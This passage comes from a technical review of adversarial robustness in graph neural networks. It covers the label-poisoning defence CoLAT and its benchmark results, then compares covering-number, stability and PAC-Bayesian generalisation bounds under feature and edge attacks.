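The product $z_i \cdot z_j$ is 1 when the two lists are identical, and γ is a margin between 0 and 1. Training draws neighbours with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. A node with a wrong label tends to fit badly with its neighbours, so its average loss is high. Each round then has four stages:

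1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
2. Update the detector on the same labels.
3. Select the labelled nodes with the highest average loss, up to a limit of 3%, 5% or 10%.
4. Give each selected node a different label, namely the one that most increases the classifier's error.

The tests used attacks from earlier work, including NTK, which is a binary attack, and SMulti, which handles many classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean test labels, for two shares of poisoned labels:

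| Dataset and attack | GCN, 10% | CoLAT, 10% | GCN, 30% | Best earlier defence, 30% | CoLAT, 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora-ML, NTK | 64.7 | 77.7 | 46.3 | 46.6 | 53.4 |
| Cora-ML, SMulti | 66.7 | 78.8 | 35.6 | 48.9 | 67.4 |
| Citeseer, NTK | 67.2 | 72.9 | 33.2 | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| Citeseer, SMulti | 67.4 | 71.4 | 41.0 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| PubMed, NTK | 69.4 | 77.1 | 35.2 | 45.7 | 76.4 |
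| PubMed, SMulti | 74.3 | 78.4 | 49.9 | 54.7 | 71.1 |

CoLAT gained 4 to 13 points over an ordinary GCN when 10% of the labels were poisoned, and 7 to 41 points when 30% were. With unpoisoned labels, it did slightly better than the GCN on all three networks. But PIGNN, a method designed for random label errors, beat CoLAT on Citeseer when SMulti poisoned 20% of the labels, reaching 69.8% compared with 62.0%.

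Two examples suggest that CoLAT does not work by repairing labels. In the first, on Cora-ML, SMulti had poisoned 28 labels. CoLAT restored 10 of them, moved 7 to another wrong class and flipped 13 labels that had been correct. The number of wrong labels rose from 28 to 31, yet test accuracy rose by 12 points. In the second, under NTK, CoLAT restored no labels and accuracy still rose by 10 points.

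The attacker chose its 28 labels to do as much harm as possible, so replacing some of them with less harmful errors may help on its own. Labels that keep changing are also harder for the classifier to memorize. An experiment by Bissessur and colleagues suggests that repeated changes help. Using the detector only once, to correct labels before training, raised accuracy under SMulti at 20% by about 8 points, compared with about 26 for the full method.

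The choice of nodes matters just as much. Under SMulti at 30%, selecting nodes by the classifier's loss, without the detector, gained about 5 points, while the full method gained 31. This advantage depends on linked nodes sharing a class. On Actor, a heterophilic network, CoLAT gained nothing under NTK and about 4 points under SMulti, and it lost 1.7 points with clean labels.

None of these attacks were designed with CoLAT in mind. They chose labels by approximating the GNN with a simpler linear or kernel model. An adaptive attacker could give neighbouring labelled nodes the same wrong label. Because their labels would match, the detector would be less likely to flag them.

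### Where transfer remains untested

The evidence that the gains hold is strongest in a narrow setting, where GPRGNN is trained with self-training on a clean graph from a small citation network, then attacked by changing edges within a budget close to the one used in training. The test attacks in that setting were adaptive, and training on the wider perturbation set was safer. The intrusion detectors and CoLAT were tested against a greater variety of attacks, but none of those attacks were designed against them.

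Gosch and colleagues say their study does not cover feature changes, injected nodes or link prediction (predicting missing edges). They expect the same training could be applied to these problems, provided the model stays differentiable. That would mean training on the new kind of attack rather than relying on robustness to edge changes to carry over.

Training against edge changes may even make a model more vulnerable to feature changes. In the averaging example, a weight on the node's own score that was high enough to resist two false edges was too high to resist a change to that score. A GPRGNN that has learned to weight a node's own features more heavily than its neighbours' could therefore be easier to attack through those features. Running a feature attack on the existing edge-trained models would be a simple way to test this.

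## What does learning theory say about when robustness generalises?

Learning theory can put an upper bound on how much worse a model does on new nodes under attack than on the attacked nodes it trained on. The published bounds tighten with more labelled nodes and loosen with larger attacks, more layers and larger weights. Most are too loose to predict accuracy. They also depend on the number of labelled nodes, not the number of attacked graphs, so they can't be used to work out how many attacked graphs to generate.

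### The adversarial generalisation gap

Let $\tilde{\ell}_i$ be the loss at node i after the worst permitted attack. With n labelled training nodes, the adversarial generalisation gap is

$$\text{gap} = \text{average } \tilde{\ell} \text{ on new nodes} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{\ell}_i$$

A model with a small gap can still perform poorly. A model that correctly classifies 95% of attacked training nodes and 70% of attacked new ones has a gap of 25 percentage points. One that classifies 50% of both correctly has no gap but is less accurate on new nodes.

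Adversarial training can widen the generalisation gap. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) give the larger gap seen in adversarially trained GNNs as the reason for their work in *Adversarial Robust Generalization of Graph Neural Networks*.

### Why shared edges are a problem

The textbook argument assumes that training examples are independent. If a model errs on 20% of nodes, its error rate on 140 independent nodes has a standard error of √(0.16/140), or 3.4 points. If the nodes instead come in groups of five that the model gets all right or all wrong, there are only 28 independent groups, and the standard error rises to 7.6 points.

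Real nodes aren't tied together so strictly, but a GNN adds each node's features into its neighbours' sums, so changes at different nodes interact. *Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency*, a 2025 study of clean graphs, models the nodes as steps of a random process. Its error bound is looser when the process takes longer to stop depending on its starting point. The study also argues that combining neighbours can itself create dependence.

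### The covering-number bound

A trained model was chosen because it did well on the training nodes, so its training error is a biased guide. Covering numbers deal with this by bounding the gap for every model that training could have produced. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and there is a list of M models such that every allowed model's adversarial loss is within r of some listed model's, at every node. For n independent nodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed model then satisfies

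$$\text{gap} \leq 2r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The smallest possible M is the covering number.

Two models that agree on the clean graph may disagree on an attacked one, so the list has to work for every altered input. Cao and colleagues also cover the perturbation set, using a finite selection of altered feature matrices to represent the infinitely many possible ones. They work with the whole altered matrix because a node's prediction also depends on its neighbours' features. Their bound holds with high probability and applies to several GNN designs.

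In this kind of argument, the list gets longer when the attack is larger, because there are more altered inputs to cover. It also gets longer when the model has more layers, larger weights or a graph filter that amplifies its input, because predictions can then spread further apart. If M stays the same, quadrupling the number of labelled nodes halves the square-root term.

This method can give very loose bounds. As a rough example, a two-layer GCN for Cora with 16 hidden units has 1,433 × 16 + 16 × 7 = 23,040 weights. If each can take ten values, ln M is about 53,000, and with 140 labelled nodes the square root is about 14. The gap can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here. Covers built from the sizes of the weights can be much smaller, but *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph* (2026), which uses the same technique on clean graphs, notes that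 covering numbers are generally suboptimal.

### The stability bound

*Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025), by the same five researchers, instead uses uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training node changes the trained model. If the replacement changes the expected loss at any node by at most β, the expected generalisation gap is at most β.

The proof assumes that:

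- the loss and its gradient change gradually as the weights, features or graph filter change;
- the same is true of the non-linear function in each layer;
- the features and weights stay within fixed limits.

Activation functions such as tanh satisfy the second condition. ReLU, the usual choice in GCNs, replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives it a kink at zero, so it fails the condition, and the theorem doesn't strictly cover the standard GCN.

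For L layers, T training updates and a learning rate of η, the bound for feature attacks of size ε is

$$\text{expected gap} \leq O\left((\eta L C)^T \left(\alpha\varepsilon + \frac{LC}{n}\right)\right)$$

where α measures how sharply the gradient responds to changed features, and C combines the sizes of the weights, features and graph filter.

The 1/n term in the bracket comes from comparing two training runs whose data differ in one of the n labelled nodes. Each update uses a randomly chosen node, so the runs use different data only about once in n updates. The attack term arises because the attacker can change its perturbation when the weights change. For example, if the loss is $w\tilde{x}$ and the attacker can pick any $\tilde{x}$ between −ε and ε, the worst loss is ε|w|, and its slope jumps by 2ε as w passes zero. A tiny difference in weights can therefore produce a noticeably different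 update, however many labelled nodes there are.

Depth matters mostly through its effect on C. In C, the filter's size, measured by its largest row sum, is raised to the power 4 with two layers, 8 with three and 13 with four. If that size is 2, its contribution grows from 16 to 256 to 8,192.

Normalising the filter helps a great deal here. Suppose nodes have between 1 and 99 edges. Adding each node's row to its neighbours' rows gives a filter size of 100. The GCN's neighbour weights, without self-edges, give at most about 10, and a plain average of the neighbours gives 1.

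A second theorem, for edge attacks, replaces αε with $\alpha_g \varepsilon_A$ for an unnormalised filter and $2\alpha_g \varepsilon_A/(d_{\min}+1)$ for a normalised one, where $\alpha_g$ measures how sharply the gradient responds to a changed filter and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest number of edges at any node. Cao and colleagues measure the change to the adjacency matrix by its largest row sum, so $\varepsilon_A$ is the largest number of edge changes at any one node. This budget limits the changes at each node but not the total across the graph. Changing a single edge gives $\varepsilon_A = 1$, and in a network where some nodes have only one edge, normalising doesn't reduce this term.

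### What four times as many labels would do

Suppose that, with 140 labelled nodes, the attack term in the stability bound is 0.02 and the other term is 0.08. Using four times as many labels reduces the sum of the two terms from 0.10 to 0.04, but another fourfold increase reduces it only to 0.025, and no number of labels can bring it below the attack term's 0.02.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalization Bounds of GCNs for Adversarially Robust Node Classification*, get a different pattern for feature attacks. Their setting is transductive, and the randomness comes from which n of the graph's N nodes have labels. This avoids the need for independent nodes. Leaving out constants, their bound is

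$$\text{gap} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2N}{n(N-n)}}\;\sqrt{L}\,\left(\lVert g(A)\rVert\,\omega\right)^{L}\left(c_X + s\varepsilon\right) + \text{remainder}$$

Here $\lVert g(A)\rVert$ is the filter size, ω limits the weights in each layer, $c_X$ reflects the size of the features, and the remainder depends on n, N and the chosen confidence level. If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, s depends on how the first layer's weights are limited. It is 1 if the limit applies to the sum of the absolute weights, and the square root of the number of features (about 38 on Cora) if it applies to the sum of squares.

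The next table applies both formulas to Cora's 2,708 nodes, using the same made-up values for the stability bound:

| Labelled nodes | Stability bound: bracket | Transductive bound: first square root |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| 560 | 0.040 | 0.067 |
| 2,240 | 0.025 | 0.072 |

When few nodes have labels, quadrupling the number of labelled nodes roughly halves the transductive factor. The factor is smallest when half the nodes have labels. It rises again beyond that point because the error on a small group of test nodes is less predictable.

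The bounds also differ in their attack term, which shrinks along with the other terms as labels are added in the transductive bound but stays constant in the stability bound. These results are compatible, because the gap itself can keep shrinking even when an upper bound on it does not. The 0.02 floor may only reflect how the proof works.

### Do experiments agree?

Both teams trained GCNs on attacked features and measured the absolute difference between accuracy on attacked training nodes and attacked test nodes, averaging ten runs. Cao and colleagues used six networks, including Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, and mostly a two-layer GCN. Their results for feature attacks were:

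- The unnormalised filter gave the largest gap.
- The gap generally grew with the number of layers.
- It grew during training and then levelled off.
- Penalising large weights reduced it.

The tests of edge attacks are in an appendix. None of the four main experiments varies the number of labelled nodes, so they do not test the 1/n term.

Wen and colleagues also found that the gap was larger with an unnormalised filter and smaller with penalised weights. Compressing the features to a half or a quarter of their original number steadily reduced the gap. Adding layers raised the gap at first, but it then stabilised or fell. They attribute this to over-smoothing, where a deep GCN gives all nodes nearly the same representation. At six layers, GCNII, a design that feeds the first layer's output into every later layer, tended to have a smaller gap than a plain GCN.

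The experiments did vary the share of labelled nodes, and the gap was large when that share was very small or very large, as the transductive formula predicts. This is the most specific agreement between theory and experiment. The other results mostly confirm trends that many theories would predict, since large weights and deep networks tend to overfit even without an attacker.

A model can also have a smaller gap because it does worse in training. An over-smoothed GCN, for example, may misclassify training and test nodes at similar rates, so interpreting these plots also requires test accuracy.

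Memorisation could also affect the evaluation. Wen and colleagues tried to avoid this by attacking the test nodes only after training, but the clean test nodes were already in the training graph.

### How far above the real gap?

The stability bound can be very large because it contains the factor $(\eta L C)^T$. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, L = 2 layers and C = 10, this factor is $2^T$, or about $10^{30}$ after T = 100 updates, whereas the measured gap levelled off. If ηLC is below 1, the formula has the opposite fault, because it shrinks towards zero as training continues. Cao and colleagues list an earlier stability bound for ordinary neural networks under attack that grows only in proportion to T.

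The transductive bound is less extreme. With the standard 140 labels on Cora, the remainder alone is about 0.56 at 95% confidence. The model-dependent term is about 3.4, for seven classes and a margin of 1, multiplied by the sizes of the weights, features and filter. Unless those sizes are small, the total exceeds 1 and the bound rules nothing out. Wen and colleagues say that the bound may become vacuous as layers are added.

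Both bounds also assume a stronger attacker than the one used in training. They take the exact worst case separately for each node, so the attacker can alter the graph differently for each node and use the full budget every time. Gosch and colleagues' attack has to produce one graph for all the nodes, and its 20 steps may not find the most harmful graph. If a short attack underestimates the training error, adding the bound to the measured error gives no guarantee.

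### Labelled nodes are not attacked graphs

The n in these formulas stays at 140 on Cora whether the program makes one attacked graph or 2,990. Extra attacked graphs may still lower the error on attacked training nodes, but the bounds take that error as given and limit only how far the error on unseen nodes can exceed it. A longer run with more attacked graphs has a larger T, which loosens the stability bound whenever ηLC exceeds 1. The measured effects of adding adversarial examples therefore neither confirm nor refute these rates.

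Pseudo-labels don't simply raise n either, because they all derive from the original 140 labels, and the proofs assume that every label is correct.

### Which settings do the bounds cover?

For tasks that classify whole graphs, independence is a more reasonable assumption. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network* (2024) bounds the gap through the effect of random changes to the weights. For m training graphs, leaving out the confidence term, the bound has the form

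$$\text{gap} \leq O\left(\frac{B+\varepsilon}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity}}{m}}\right)$$

where B limits the size of each node's features and γ is the margin required in training. Four times as many graphs halve it. With B = 1, an attack of ε = 0.1 makes it 10% larger.

*PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tightens this approach. It replaces a factor that grows with the width of the hidden layers with one based on the number of classes. The attacker may change features by up to ε and edges without limit. The generalisation gap can stay bounded because the normalised filter never amplifies its input overall, whatever the edges are. But the training error must then account for an attacker who replaces every edge, so it would be high for a model that relies on edges.

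| Bound | One example is | New data | Permitted changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cao and colleagues, stability | a labelled node | nodes from the same distribution, with one underlying graph | features or edges |
| Wen and colleagues | a labelled node | unlabelled nodes already in the graph | features |
| Liang and colleagues | a whole graph | graphs from the same distribution | features within ε, any edges |

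None of the three covers the setting in which Gosch and colleagues tested GPRGNN, where new nodes join a graph with their own edges and an attacker then changes some of those edges. Theory for new nodes is at an early stage even without an attacker. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification* (2025) covers only GCNs with one or two layers, treats the neighbour weights of existing nodes as fixed, and describes its results as preliminary. The November 2026 theory of single large graphs lets the graph itself vary at random. It uses covering numbers because sharper tools, such as the one behind Wen and colleagues' bound, don't yet work in that setting.
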